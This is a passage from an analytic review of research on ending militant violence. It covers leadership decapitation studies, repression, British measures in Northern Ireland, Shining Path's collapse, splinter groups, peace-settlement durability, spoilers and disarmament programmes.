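Jenna Jordan, an American political scientist who is sceptical of leadership removal, objected in *Article Review 15* (2012) that studying only attempts to remove leaders can't show whether governments should make them. That would require a comparison with groups whose leaders nobody had targeted. Johnston had partly anticipated this with a second analysis, which compared years with successful attempts, years with failed ones and similar years with none. Successes raised the chance of a government victory by about 29 percentage points, while failures made almost no difference. Jordan's other objections are harder to answer. Johnston's data end in 2003, just before the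 United States greatly expanded its drone strikes, and cover only top leaders.

Anouk Rigterink applied the same idea to American drone strikes in Pakistan in *The Wane of Command* (2021) and got a different result. Groups carried out more attacks after a strike killed their leader than after a strike missed him. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 48 to 70 percent. Rigterink thinks the new leaders struggled to control their men. She and Johnston may both be right, since losing a leader could make a group more violent for a few months and still make it more likely to collapse.

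### Do groups survive the loss of a leader?

Jordan concluded from her first study that removing a group's leaders might even invigorate it, according to Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010). She looked at 298 removals of leaders from 96 groups between 1945 and 2004. Groups with fewer than 25 members collapsed afterwards 54 percent of the time, and groups with more than 10,000 did so 9 percent of the time. Among groups that never had a leader removed, 70 percent collapsed, a higher share than among those that did.

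That comparison is biased against leadership removal. A group that falls apart in its first year gives the police little time to catch its leader, so it usually counts as one that kept its leader. A group that lasts 30 years may lose several. Long survival therefore makes losing a leader more likely, and losing a leader may also prolong survival.

In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Price dealt with this problem by using survival analysis, which counts the years before a group lost a leader as years without a loss. He studied 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008, nearly all of which had carried out at least four attacks and killed somebody. Groups that had lost a leader to death or capture were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as those that had not, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted. The effect was strongest in young groups, had halved by the time a group was about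 ten years old, and had perhaps disappeared by twenty.

Price argues that terrorist leaders are unusually hard to replace because they rely on charisma, avoid writing down how the group works in case the police find the records, and have reason to fear capable deputies. Jordan replies that some groups do have rules and records. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, for example, ran a bureaucracy despite the risk.

Price also published simple counts, from which the following percentages come.

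| Members | Ended, leader killed or captured | Ended, no leader killed or captured |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 36 of 37 (97 percent) | 8 of 11 (73 percent) |
| 100–999 | 39 of 63 (62 percent) | 13 of 24 (54 percent) |
| 1,000–10,000 | 14 of 25 (56 percent) | 13 of 27 (48 percent) |
| More than 10,000 | 4 of 6 (67 percent) | 10 of 14 (71 percent) |
| All | 93 of 131 (71 percent) | 44 of 76 (58 percent) |

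The groups that lost leaders were smaller on average. This is the selection effect from the invented example, though it is mild here. If both columns had the same mix of group sizes, the gap would shrink from 13 points to about 10.

A bigger worry is that a leader's capture or death may be part of the group's end rather than its cause. Belgian police caught the leader of the Communist Combatant Cells together with three companions, and Sri Lankan soldiers killed the head of the Tamil Tigers only after trapping his last fighters. A dataset would show both groups ending in the year they lost their leaders, but it would be wrong to attribute their ends entirely to those losses.

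Price also looked at groups whose leaders died of illness or in accidents rather than through government action. These groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not lost a leader in this way. This supports his view that leaders matter, but the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and is based on at most 16 deaths. None of these groups ended in the year the leader died. This may mean that some of the immediate effect of capturing a leader comes from other things the police or soldiers do at the same time, but there are too few cases to be confident.

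Groups usually do not collapse soon after losing a leader. Of the 131 groups that lost one, only 40 ended within two years. Jordan points out that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have ended it.

Jordan found religious groups especially resilient, while Price writes that they were almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader. Price appears to have misread his own model. Among groups that have not lost a leader, it puts the yearly risk of ending for a religious group at about 0.23 times that for a nationalist one. Losing a leader multiplies this ratio by nearly five, to a little over 1, so the two kinds of group are about equally likely to end after losing a leader. Religious groups didn't do worse in his counts either, since 17 of the 36 that lost leaders ended, compared with 23 of 36 nationalist groups.

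Jordan later assembled 1,276 cases of leadership targeting from 1970 to 2016. In *Leadership Decapitation*, a favourable review of the resulting book, Miller (2023) reports that Jordan still considers the method largely ineffective. Jordan argues that groups survive if they have a working bureaucracy, community support and an ideology that doesn't depend on one person. Hamas has all three and survived 81 such incidents. This fits fairly well with Price's finding about age, since young groups have had little time to build institutions.

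Researchers disagree about whether arresting or killing a group's leader works better, so the evidence doesn't settle whether police or soldiers should go after the leader. Cronin thinks arrests have tended to work better. Johnston and Jordan both found that killing the top leader worked better, and Price found no reliable difference. Jordan's first study favoured arrests for second-tier leaders, possibly because those captured give their captors information.

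Recent cases are no easier to interpret. Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, in September 2024, and Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire two months later. But Israel had already blown up thousands of the group's pagers and killed many of its commanders before Nasrallah's death, and it invaded southern Lebanon afterward. Indian security forces killed the general secretary of the country's Maoists in May 2025, during an offensive that was also taking the group's territory. Nobody can say how either group would have fared if only its leader had died.

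### Repression in democracies and autocracies

*Repression Hurts* (2013), by Ursula Daxecker and Michael Hess, compares harsher and milder governments. It combines Jones and Libicki's list of groups with yearly ratings of state violence, such as torture, political killings and the imprisonment of people for their beliefs. In democracies, groups facing more repression tended to last longer. This pattern did not appear in autocracies.

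Voters in a democracy expect the government to obey the law, so a government that uses torture can lose support, and the group can gain sympathisers. Journalists and courts also make abuses harder to hide. An autocracy has less of a reputation to lose, and it can frighten people out of helping the group.

This supports one part of the case for policing, that governments should arrest the right people and leave their neighbours alone. But the ratings describe a whole country in a given year, and a government may treat one group far more brutally than another. A group's resilience may also be a cause of torture rather than a result, since a democracy that tortures prisoners has often been fighting a stubborn group for years.

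The study says little about whether police or soldiers do better, because either can be repressive.

### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

Comparing periods within one conflict avoids many of the differences between countries. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (2009), by Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte, uses data from 1969 to 1992 to estimate whether the risk of another republican attack rose or fell after each of six British measures.

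| Measure | Date | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Falls Curfew | July 1970 | Soldiers sealed off a Catholic part of Belfast and searched houses |
| Internment | From August 1971 | The authorities held suspects without trial |
| Operation Motorman | July 1972 | Soldiers retook districts that armed groups had closed to them |
| Criminalisation | From 1976 | New prisoners lost their special status, and police took over the lead from the army |
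| Loughgall | May 1987 | Soldiers ambushed and killed eight IRA members |
| Gibraltar | March 1988 | Soldiers shot dead three unarmed IRA members who were planning a bombing |

Of the six measures, only Operation Motorman was followed by a clear fall in the risk of attack. There was no sign that the other five deterred anyone, and the evidence as a whole pointed more to violent backlash than to deterrence. Internment is the best-known example. Soldiers arrested many of the wrong people, at first almost all of them Catholics, and killings rose steeply over the next few months.

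These results are a problem for advocates of both policing and military force. The one measure that seemed to work involved more than 20,000 soldiers. Criminalisation, the measure closest to policing, did not reduce attacks, and it led to the prison protests and hunger strikes that helped Sinn Féin become a serious political party.

Motorman may have reduced violence less than it appears to have. It came at the end of the worst month of the worst year of the conflict, and violence that reaches an extreme usually falls somewhat whatever a government does. Ten days earlier, on Bloody Friday, the IRA had set off about 20 bombs in Belfast and killed nine people, which angered many Catholics as well as Protestants. The government launched the operation then because it expected less resistance. A statistical model that dates the change to the end of July can't easily separate the effect of the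 operation from that of the reaction to the bombs.

Operation Motorman itself may well have reduced the IRA's attacks, though, because soldiers took over the closed districts where the group had built and stored bombs. But the IRA fought on for another 25 years, so the operation did not end the group.

### The capture of Abimael Guzmán

Shining Path began its war in Peru in 1980, led by Abimael Guzmán, a former philosophy professor. It grew to several thousand fighters and controlled large parts of the Andean countryside. A truth commission later estimated that the conflict killed about 69,000 people and blamed the group for just over half of the deaths reported to it.

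In 1990 Peru's counterterrorism police set up a small intelligence unit under an officer named Benedicto Jiménez. Its detectives, sometimes disguised as street sweepers or couples, followed suspects to more senior people instead of arresting everyone they identified. Raids on safe houses produced documents and a video of Guzmán, whose appearance the police had been unsure of.

By the middle of 1992, detectives were watching a house in Lima where a young dancer gave lessons. Her household threw away too much rubbish for the number of people who officially lived there. The detectives searched the rubbish and found cigarette ends of Guzmán's brand and packaging from medicine for psoriasis, which he was known to have. They arrested him on 12 September without killing anyone. They also caught his deputy and partner, Elena Iparraguirre, and found records that helped them make further arrests.

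Guzmán had prepared no successor, as Price notes. The following year, from prison, he called for a peace agreement, and the group split between those who obeyed him and those who fought on. Police and soldiers caught the new leader, Óscar Ramírez Durand, in 1999. A few hundred fighters survived in remote valleys where farmers grow coca, but they no longer had any chance of taking over the state.

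This case shows that police can cripple an insurgency far too large for them to arrest one member at a time, though the police here had help. Many peasants in the highlands had turned against Shining Path after it murdered village leaders and closed markets. From about 1990 the army armed thousands of them with shotguns and supported their patrols. By 1992 these patrols had driven the group out of much of the countryside around Ayacucho, its original base. That May the government also offered shorter sentences to members who surrendered and informed on others.

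Some of the state's violence did not help end the group, and the detectives who caught Guzmán did not need it. Soldiers massacred villagers in the 1980s, and in November 1991 an army death squad murdered 15 people, including an eight-year-old boy, at a barbecue in Lima.

Miller reports that Jordan attributes Shining Path's decline mainly to weak organisation and lost community support rather than to the arrests. Jordan is probably right about the countryside, where the decline had begun before September 1992. Her explanation fits Lima less well. The group was at its most dangerous there in mid-1992, and in July it killed 25 people with a truck bomb in a wealthy district. Its campaign in the city weakened soon after the September arrest.

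Most likely, the patrols and the army took away Shining Path's rural base, while detectives removed Guzmán, who might have rebuilt it. The detectives could watch a house for weeks because the government still controlled Lima, and they could not have done so in a village that Shining Path ran. Because they took Guzmán alive, he was able to divide his followers by calling for peace.

### What a convincing test would need

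A better study would record what the government did against every group in every year, including arrests that led nowhere and offensives that failed. It would include groups that were still active when the study period ended. It would also need some records of cells that police broke up before their first attack, which survive mostly in court files and secret archives.

Researchers would then compare groups that were similar in size, age, territory, weapons, local support and foreign sponsors before the government chose its method. Measuring these traits afterwards would bias the comparison, because a group that police had already damaged would look as if it had always been small.

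Even closely matched groups can differ in ways nobody recorded, so the best evidence would come from cases where something close to chance decided which group faced which method. One source is failed attempts on leaders, which can be compared with successful ones. Another would be a new police unit or informant law that reached some regions earlier than others for administrative reasons, provided that violence had been following similar trends in those regions beforehand.

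The study would also have to be large. Judging by Gaibulloev and Sandler's figures, an established group has about a 4 percent chance of ending in any year. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need roughly 550 group-years with a method and 550 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its effect if it doubled that figure to 8 percent. If the method raised it only to 5 percent, they would need about 6,700 of each. Johnston's whole dataset has 928 campaign-years, and the government made an attempt on a leader in only 103 of those he compared.

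Researchers could study fewer groups if they measured attacks instead of endings, because attacks are much more common. They would have to include attacks by splinter groups and successors, and count the civilians whom the government killed or imprisoned. Otherwise a method could seem successful even though the violence had continued under another name or the state was now committing more of it.

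Governments are unlikely to let researchers decide which group faces the army. But a government creating a new detective unit usually can't send it everywhere at once, and it could draw lots to decide which districts get it first. A group might move its attacks to the districts still waiting, so researchers would need to track attacks there too.

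## Whether splintering ends violence or multiplies it

Governments often try to divide the armed groups they are fighting, hoping that two weak groups will be easier to beat than one strong one, but both groups may keep fighting.

### Splits, desertions and divided movements

In a clean split, part of a group leaves together and founds a new organisation with its own leaders. Deserters leave a few at a time without forming a new group, as when the Weather Underground's fugitives began turning themselves in.

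Other movements never had a single organisation to split. *A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour 2012) describes how Jewish resistance fighters in occupied Poland belonged to separate organisations that had grown out of rival pre-war parties. Most rebel groups that join a civil war already under way are not splinters either. *Fueling Factionalism?* (Duursma and Fliervoet 2020) cites a count of 149 such groups between 1975 and 2013, of which only 59 had broken away from another group.

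Some changes only look like splits. After 2001 al-Qaeda gave its regional branches more authority, and American officials described this as fragmentation. Perkoski (2015), in *Organizational Fragmentation and the Trajectory of Militant Splinter Groups*, argues that the change was a sensible defence, because a loose network is harder to destroy. By his count, about a third of terrorist groups do split at some point, and the original group often survives.

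### Why groups split

Perkoski sorts splits by whether members disagreed about strategy, ideology, or which leader to follow. Disputes over strategy are usually about whether to keep fighting or how violent to be. Some groups split over several of these issues at once, and others split without a specific disagreement, because members are frightened or the campaign is making no progress.

The way a group is run can make a dispute harder to contain. Stern (2022), in *Why Do Rebels Split?*, argues that factions form in centralised groups when leaders shut junior members out of decisions. A foreign sponsor can also cause a split by funding both a leader and his rival, which makes the rival strong enough to leave but not to take over.

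State violence can unite a group against a common enemy or break it apart. Livia Schubiger's *One for All* (2023), which covers armed groups from 1946 to 2008, found that massive state violence against the civilians a group claimed to represent made a split more likely. Such violence brings in new recruits and strengthens bonds within small units, but disrupts coordination between them. Fighters may end up loyal to their comrades rather than to the organisation.

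### Peace talks

Negotiations can split a group. While it is only fighting, it can avoid arguing about its exact aims, but its negotiators have to say what they would accept, and some members will find it too little. Others may object to who is representing them. Talks also tend to bring a lull in the fighting, which makes it safer for a commander to leave the group.

Duursma and Fliervoet compared how often rebel groups splintered with and without a peace process, using 1,818 yearly observations of groups at war between 1975 and 2011. A group had a 3.3 percent chance of losing a breakaway faction in a year with a peace process, compared with 0.5 percent in a year without one. The risk was highest, at 11.6 percent, in years when talks continued without producing an agreement, and was 2.9 percent in years when the parties signed one. The researchers had expected the start of talks and the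 signing of an agreement to be the riskiest times.

Part of that pattern may reflect reverse causation, since a split during talks can prevent an agreement that year. Governments may also open talks because they see that a group is already dividing. When Duursma and Fliervoet compared only similar years, their estimates implied that a peace process roughly tripled the odds of a split, rather than multiplying them by six. The evidence is also thin, because only 29 factions in their data broke away while the original group was actively fighting.

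Earlier studies dated each split to when the splinter group first fought, which can be misleading. Only 14 of 53 splinter groups fought in the year they broke away, and the average delay was 3.4 years. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which left another Philippine rebel group after a 1976 peace agreement, took 13 years to appear in the conflict data. In 2011, a faction that wanted full independence broke away from the Front, whose leaders were negotiating for autonomy.

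### How a split can help a government

People who leave a group take money, weapons and contacts with them. They also know where their former comrades hide, and the two sides may start killing each other. In *Splinters and Schisms*, Mahoney (2020) compared what happened to each side after nationalist movements split. According to Duursma and Fliervoet's summary, the larger core group tended to survive, while smaller splinters often collapsed early under attack from the government and their bigger rivals. The splinters that survived had trouble recruiting.

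A split may also leave the government with a moderate group it can make a deal with. Kathleen Cunningham found that states were more likely to make concessions to divided movements than to united ones. But she argues that governments sometimes use concessions as a tactic, without trying to settle the underlying dispute.

Driscoll (2012), in *Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?*, argues that fragmentation can help end a civil war. His main case is Tajikistan, where rival militias fought over the state after the Soviet Union collapsed. In his model, civilian rulers win over militia commanders one by one with promises of future wealth, then play them off against each other. This partly avoids the commitment problem, because a commander who brings his militia into the army keeps his guns and can rebel if the government cheats him.

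A commander can also rebel to gain a better position. In early 1996 Mahmud Khudoiberdiyev, a militia commander who had helped install Tajikistan's president, joined a mutiny around the capital and was rewarded with a senior post in the presidential guard. He rebelled again in August 1997, two months after the government had signed a peace agreement with the opposition. This time the army, which now included some former opposition fighters, drove him out.

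Driscoll told the news site Eurasianet that the wars in Tajikistan and Georgia ended through "micro-level" negotiations rather than international intervention. That understates the outside help Tajikistan received, since the United Nations mediated the 1997 agreement and Russian troops supported the government. His approach also puts warlords in charge of parts of the state, which is a serious drawback.

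### Competing through violence

Groups that claim to represent the same people compete for recruits, money and attention. They sometimes try to win by attacking more often or more spectacularly than their rivals, which researchers call outbidding. A new splinter group has a particular reason to do this because few people have heard of it and it needs to show that it is more committed than the group it left.

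The theory that splintering multiplies violence is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *More Combatant Groups, More Terror?* (2012), Michael Findley and Joseph Young found little support for the idea that terrorism generally increases with the number of groups. Splinter groups are also sometimes less extreme than the groups they leave. Hassan Hattab, for example, left Algeria's GIA because it was massacring civilians.

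There is better evidence that divided movements are harder to make peace with. David Cunningham found in 2006 that civil wars with more parties tend to last longer, because each party able to keep fighting can block a settlement. *Causal Pathways of Rebel Defection from Negotiated Settlements* describes how rebel factions that rejected Darfur's 2006 peace agreement formed a new alliance with militias outside the talks. Rebels who have already disarmed can also be in danger, and *Either with us or against us* (2026) documents selective violence against them after their groups fragmented.

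Whether groups fight each other depends only partly on how many there are. Bakke and her co-authors also consider whether shared institutions bind the groups and whether one group is much stronger than the rest. They expect the most infighting where many groups of similar strength have no institution to settle their quarrels.

Chechnya shows why institutions might matter. In 1990 and 1991 its nationalist organisations worked together through a national congress and hardly fought each other. In 1993 the Chechen president, Dzhokhar Dudayev, dissolved parliament, and his supporters and opponents soon clashed. Russia's invasion in 1994 brought most of them back together. After the war, rival commanders ran against each other for president, and by 1998 they were fighting across the republic. Bakke and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases do not test it.

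### Which splinters last

Perkoski studied a random sample of 300 militant groups that had killed at least one person between 1970 and 2012. About 30 percent had begun as splinters. The table shows the average lifespans of groups formed before 2003, then the estimated yearly risk of ending for all 300. The risk estimates are adjusted for differences such as ideology and the wealth of the country.

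| How the group formed | Average years active | Yearly risk of ending, compared with non-splinters |
|---|---|---|
| Not from a split | 11 | |
| Split over strategy | 13 | 44 percent lower |
| Split over ideology | 10 | 34 percent lower, but not statistically significant |
| Split over leaders | 7 | About the same |
| Split over several issues or none | 4 | 93 percent higher |

Perkoski argues that splinter groups with one clear complaint last longer because they attract people who agree with each other, so leaders can trust their recruits and have fewer feuds to manage. If the complaint is that the old group has become too moderate, the recruits will be hardliners. He found that only splits over strategy tended to produce groups that were both long-lived and especially deadly. He again links a single shared grievance to survival in *Divided Not Conquered* (2022).

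Perkoski found that splinters as a whole were no more likely to end in a given year than other militant groups, many of which are also small and fragile. This seems to contradict Mahoney's finding, but Mahoney compared splinters with the larger groups they had left.

The reasons for a split are also hard to establish. Members rarely leave for only one reason, but a splinter that lasts has years to simplify the story of its founding. If it collapses in a feud, it will look in hindsight as if its members never agreed on anything. This could explain some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

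### The Real IRA leaves

In July 1997 the IRA renewed its ceasefire, and in September Sinn Féin accepted the conditions for joining all-party talks. These included a commitment to exclusively peaceful methods and the disarmament of all paramilitary groups.

Michael McKevitt, who was in charge of the IRA's weapons, had been meeting other sceptics in secret since 1994. They believed the IRA's constitution forbade it to give up arms before Britain withdrew. McKevitt tried to change the policy from inside, lost, and left that autumn with one of the IRA's best bomb-makers to found the Real IRA.

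The new group therefore had the skills to start making large bombs almost at once. At its first meeting, the bomb-maker wanted to concentrate on killing soldiers and police, while another leader wanted to set off car bombs in towns. The leadership let the car bombing go ahead, which led to the Omagh bombing the following summer.

The IRA kept its political party and most of its members and weapons, but had lost some of its fiercest opponents of compromise. Republicans had always refused to sit in a Northern Ireland legislature, but in May 1998, 331 of 350 Sinn Féin delegates voted to let members sit in the new assembly.

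Perkoski argues that the Real IRA survived because its members agreed with one another, which let McKevitt give local units freedom and set up a reserve leadership. He contrasts it with the Irish National Liberation Army (INLA), which broke away from another branch of the IRA in 1974. The INLA also opposed a ceasefire, but it attracted both militants who wanted to fight and socialists who wanted a political party. Eleven leaders of its political wing resigned within about a year, and its factions later killed each other.

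The contrast between the INLA and the Real IRA explains feuding well but survival poorly. The INLA did not call a ceasefire until August 1998, after more than 23 years, while the Real IRA lasted about 15 years before it merged with other dissidents in 2012. The Real IRA's unity also did not protect it from infiltration. McKevitt confided in David Rupert, an American working for the FBI and British intelligence, whose evidence helped convict McKevitt of directing terrorism in 2003.

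### When a weaker group means more violence

A split can weaken an organisation and still increase the violence. Suppose a group has ten cells that together carry out 20 attacks a year. Some accept a ceasefire and stop fighting, while the rest form a splinter in which each cell attacks twice as often as before. The total falls to 12 attacks a year if three cells join the splinter, but rises to 24 if six do.

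The total number of attacks also depends on how long the splinter lasts. If the undivided group had fought for another five years at 20 attacks a year, it would have carried out 100. A splinter of three cells that carries out 12 a year for ten years will carry out 120, even though there are fewer attacks each year than before the split.

Splits can also end a campaign. After the death of Wadie Haddad, who led a Palestinian group known for hijacking aircraft, his followers formed three new groups. By Perkoski's count, these killed three people between them and were inactive within five years.

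Splits in the IRA have had opposite results. In December 1969 it divided into the Officials and the Provisionals. The Officials called a ceasefire in 1972, but the Provisionals, who had by then attracted far more recruits, went on to kill about 1,700 people. McKevitt left the Provisionals in 1997. Deaths from political violence in Northern Ireland fell from about 80 a year in the early 1990s, before he left, to five or fewer in most years after 2004. The ceasefires and the peace agreement account for most of that decline, but the split did not prevent it.

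The Provisionals formed a few months after mobs burned Catholic families out of their homes in Belfast, when many people wanted armed men to defend their streets. The Real IRA, by contrast, had to recruit among people who had just voted for the Good Friday Agreement.

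## Whether peace settlements hold: disarmament and spoilers

The Good Friday Agreement survived the Real IRA, but many peace agreements fail early. In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter found that 62 percent of civil-war negotiations between 1940 and 1992 produced a signed agreement, but the parties never carried out almost half of those agreements. Only a little over 30 percent of negotiations therefore led to a settlement that took effect.

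### How often wars resume

In *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), the American political scientist Monica Duffy Toft studied what happened after civil wars ended in different ways. She looked at wars since 1940 that had killed at least 1,000 people a year in battle, which excludes Northern Ireland.

| How the war ended | Wars | Resumed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6 percent |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17 percent |
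| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22 percent |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31 percent |

If one more settlement had held, war would have resumed after 17 percent of settlements, the same rate as after government victories. When Toft adjusted for deaths, territory and ethnic or religious identity, government victories had no clear effect on the risk of another war, while rebel victories lowered it by about 11 percentage points. Much of the apparent advantage of fighting to the finish therefore comes from rebel victories, which is little help to a government deciding whether to negotiate. Rebels who can defeat a state are unusually strong, and the government they overthrow loses the taxes and army it would need to start another war.

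An earlier study of 91 civil wars, *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993* (Licklider 1995), also found settlements less stable than victories, but only in wars over identity. It also found that victories in those wars were more likely than settlements to lead to genocide, which relapse rates don't measure.

The wars that end in settlements are also different to begin with. In Toft's data they had lasted 173 months on average, compared with 66 for wars that one side won. IDOS (2015), a German development research institute, puts the ratio at eight to one. The Sri Lankan and Angolan governments both won after decades, so IDOS goes too far in adding that one-sided victories happen almost only in wars that last days or months. Still, if settlements mostly come in wars that neither side has managed to win, fighting on until somebody wins may not be an available alternative.

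Toft argues that settlements don't save lives, because the wars that ended with one killed more people per head of population. But those wars were also much longer, so many of the deaths must have come before anyone signed. She also reports that wars which resumed after a settlement were about 50 percent deadlier than resumed wars in general, but this figure is based on only five countries. The *Human Security Report 2012*, which used data from Uppsala University, found that fighting was usually much less deadly after a failed peace agreement than before it.

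### Period, peacekeepers and the Uppsala data

About two-thirds of the settlements in Toft's data came in the 1990s, while most of the victories came earlier. Comparing them is therefore partly a comparison of the years after the Cold War with the decades before, when the superpowers armed many of the losers. Settlements also had less time to fail. Toft used a survival model to account for this, and settlements still did worse than victories.

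The United Nations also began sending far more peacekeepers. Virginia Page Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), estimated that their presence cuts the risk of another war by more than half. She also found that they tend to go where peace is hardest to keep, which weakens the suspicion that outside guarantors look effective only because they choose easy cases. A settlement with peacekeepers may well be safer than a government victory without them, although Toft's simple table can't show this.

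The most detailed record of how wars end comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). The latest version of its termination dataset, 4-2024, lists when each spell of fighting began, when it ended and how. The programme counts a conflict as active once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, so it includes many small wars that Toft leaves out. It also counts a return to low-level fighting as a new episode, which makes relapse look more common. Using UCDP data, Scott Gates, Håvard Nygård and Esther Trappeniers found in *Conflict Recurrence* (2016) that more than half of conflicts recur.

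UCDP has separate codes for fighting that fades to a low level and for armed groups that cease to exist. Conflicts end in these unclear ways more often than in a victory or a peace agreement. Comparing settlements with victories therefore leaves out many endings, including some with no winner, signed agreement or disarmament.

Researchers must also decide what counts as the same war. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Conflict Recurrence Database* (2020) covers 347 conflict episodes between 1989 and 2018 and records whether renewed fighting involved the same people and the same issue. If new rebels take up arms over a different grievance, it makes little sense to blame the old peace agreement.

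### Types of spoiler

A spoiler is a leader or faction that uses violence to wreck a peace agreement. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, points out that combatants become spoilers only once there is a peace to wreck.

An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then breaks it, usually secretly, to keep the benefits of peace for as long as they strengthen him. An outside spoiler has refused to join the agreement or been left out of it, and tends to use open violence, such as murdering moderates.

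Stedman also sorts spoilers by their goals. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as safety for its followers or a share of power, though it may fight hard for that. A total spoiler wants all the power and won't change its mind. A greedy spoiler wants more when it would lose little by using violence and less when it would lose a lot.

Outsiders can respond with inducement (giving the spoiler what it wants), socialisation (rewarding and punishing it until it follows agreed rules) or coercion. Stedman recommends meeting a limited spoiler's essential demands. A greedy spoiler can join the settlement if the agreement satisfies its limited goals and war would do it too much harm. Peacemakers have to defeat a total spoiler or make it too weak to disrupt the peace.

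In Cambodia the UN used what Stedman calls the "departing train" strategy, going ahead with elections in 1993 without the Khmer Rouge, who had signed the peace agreement and then refused to disarm. In Rwanda the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers to put pressure on President Juvénal Habyarimana, who was stalling. The threat worked on him but encouraged an extremist party outside the agreement, which wanted the peacekeepers gone. In 1994 extremists launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people.

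Peacemakers have difficulty telling these types of spoiler apart in time. Greedy and total spoilers may make the same demands in the first year, and both have reason to pose as limited spoilers. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major argue in *The Perils of Profiling* (2006) that peacemakers should pay more attention to what a faction can do, because even an ambitious leader will usually accept a deal he can't overturn.

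Stedman also asks whether the leader or the followers drive the spoiling. Angola is the clearest case of spoiling driven by a leader. Stedman puts the death toll at about 300,000 after Jonas Savimbi took UNITA back to war in 1992. Savimbi's successors made peace soon after he died, though the government's army had largely defeated UNITA by then.

### How an attack destroys trust

A small faction usually can't defeat the two sides that have made peace, but it may be able to turn them against each other. In *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), Kydd and Walter use game theory to explain when this works. A government that has signed a deal with moderate rebels doesn't know whether they are sincere. When extremists attack, the government can't tell whether the moderates were unable to stop them or didn't try.

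A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the reasoning works. Suppose the government starts out 70 percent confident that the moderates are sincere. If they are insincere, they do nothing about the extremists, and there is an 80 percent chance of an attack. If they are sincere and strong, they can cut that chance to 20 percent. After an attack, the government's confidence in strong moderates should be

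$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.14}{0.38} \approx 37\%$$

If the moderates are weak, even sincere ones can only cut the chance of an attack to 70 percent. The same calculation then gives 67 percent, so the government learns very little from the attack.

| | Strong moderates | Weak moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack if they are sincere | 20 percent | 70 percent |
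| Chance of attack if they are insincere | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Government's confidence after an attack | 37 percent | 67 percent |
| Government's confidence after a quiet period | 90 percent | 78 percent |

Whether the deal survives depends on how much the government would lose if it were cheated. If it would lose as much from being cheated as it would gain from a real peace, it should continue only while it is more than 50 percent confident that it won't be cheated. At that threshold, one attack ends a deal with strong moderates but not one with weak moderates. If outside monitors could halve the loss from being cheated, the government would need to be only 33 percent confident, and the deal with strong moderates would also survive the attack.

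Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), recommend this kind of monitoring, and outside enforcement where possible. They note that a government often can't see how hard its moderate partners are trying to stop attacks. It judges them by whether bombs go off, so they can lose its trust even when they make a real effort.

### Does spoiling work?

Kydd and Walter's main case is the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Hamas, which rejected the process, set off four bombs in the weeks after the first accord of September 1993, but the process continued. In 1994 only 35 percent of Israelis thought the PLO could control terrorism even after it took over Gaza and Jericho, so the Israeli public did not take attacks as proof of the PLO's bad faith.

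In January 1996 the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, won a Palestinian election with 88 percent of the vote, which made him look strong enough to act. Bombings in February and March killed nearly 60 people, and support for the peace process fell sharply. In May, Israel's prime minister, Shimon Peres, narrowly lost to Benjamin Netanyahu, who was much more sceptical of the process.

The sequence fits the model, but Kydd and Walter knew the outcome when they chose the case. The 1996 bombings were also far deadlier than those of 1993 and hit the main Israeli cities, so Israelis might have turned against the process even if they had thought Arafat weak. And Hamas may have wanted revenge for Israel's killing of its chief bomb-maker in January 1996.

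There is better evidence that attacks change how people vote. Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor, in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (2008), compared Israeli localities and found that an attack in the three months before an election raised the local vote for right-wing parties by about 1.35 percentage points. The effect is small, but Netanyahu won by only about one point.

American University's *Spoiling for a Fight* (2016) describes research by Michael Findley and Joseph Young on many civil wars. They found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace talks, and that attacks after a lull often precede a return to war. Some of those attacks may be early signs of a war that would have resumed anyway. Young advises negotiators to expect such violence and not to treat it as proof that the other side is insincere.

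Reiter is more optimistic in *Fighting Over Peace* (2016). He studied violence after agreements around the world and found that most outside groups trying to stop a deal were too weak to do so, and that the parties generally ignored them. The danger was greatest when a deal left out a powerful faction or when a government that didn't want to comply used the outside groups. Desirée Nilsson's *Partial Peace* (2008) likewise found that signatories were no more likely to break a deal when it left out some rebels.

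The two sets of results are compatible if spoilers do the most harm before the parties sign an agreement, or when one of the signatories already wants to abandon it.

### How a disarmament programme works

Most settlements include DDR, which stands for disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration. The order of the steps varies, but they usually go roughly as follows.

Disarmament starts with registration. Commanders provide lists of their fighters, and staff check the people who turn up, because the benefits attract some who never fought. In Sierra Leone, staff might ask a man to take an assault rifle apart and put it back together. Tests like this can exclude women and children who cooked or carried loads for the fighters, or were held captive by them.

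Staff in disarmament programmes collect, record and destroy fighters' weapons. Liberia's programme, which began in December 2003, accepted people who brought a gun or 150 rounds of ammunition. Planners had expected about 38,000 fighters, but more than 100,000 people registered and handed in about 28,000 weapons. Some commanders gave ammunition to friends and relatives in return for a share of their payment from the programme.

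The next stage is cantonment, in which fighters stay in a camp for days or months while staff give them medical checks and identity cards. This stage is dangerous because the fighters are unarmed but still together and under their commanders. Liberia opened its first camp before it was ready. Fighters rioted over money, and the UN suspended the programme for four months.

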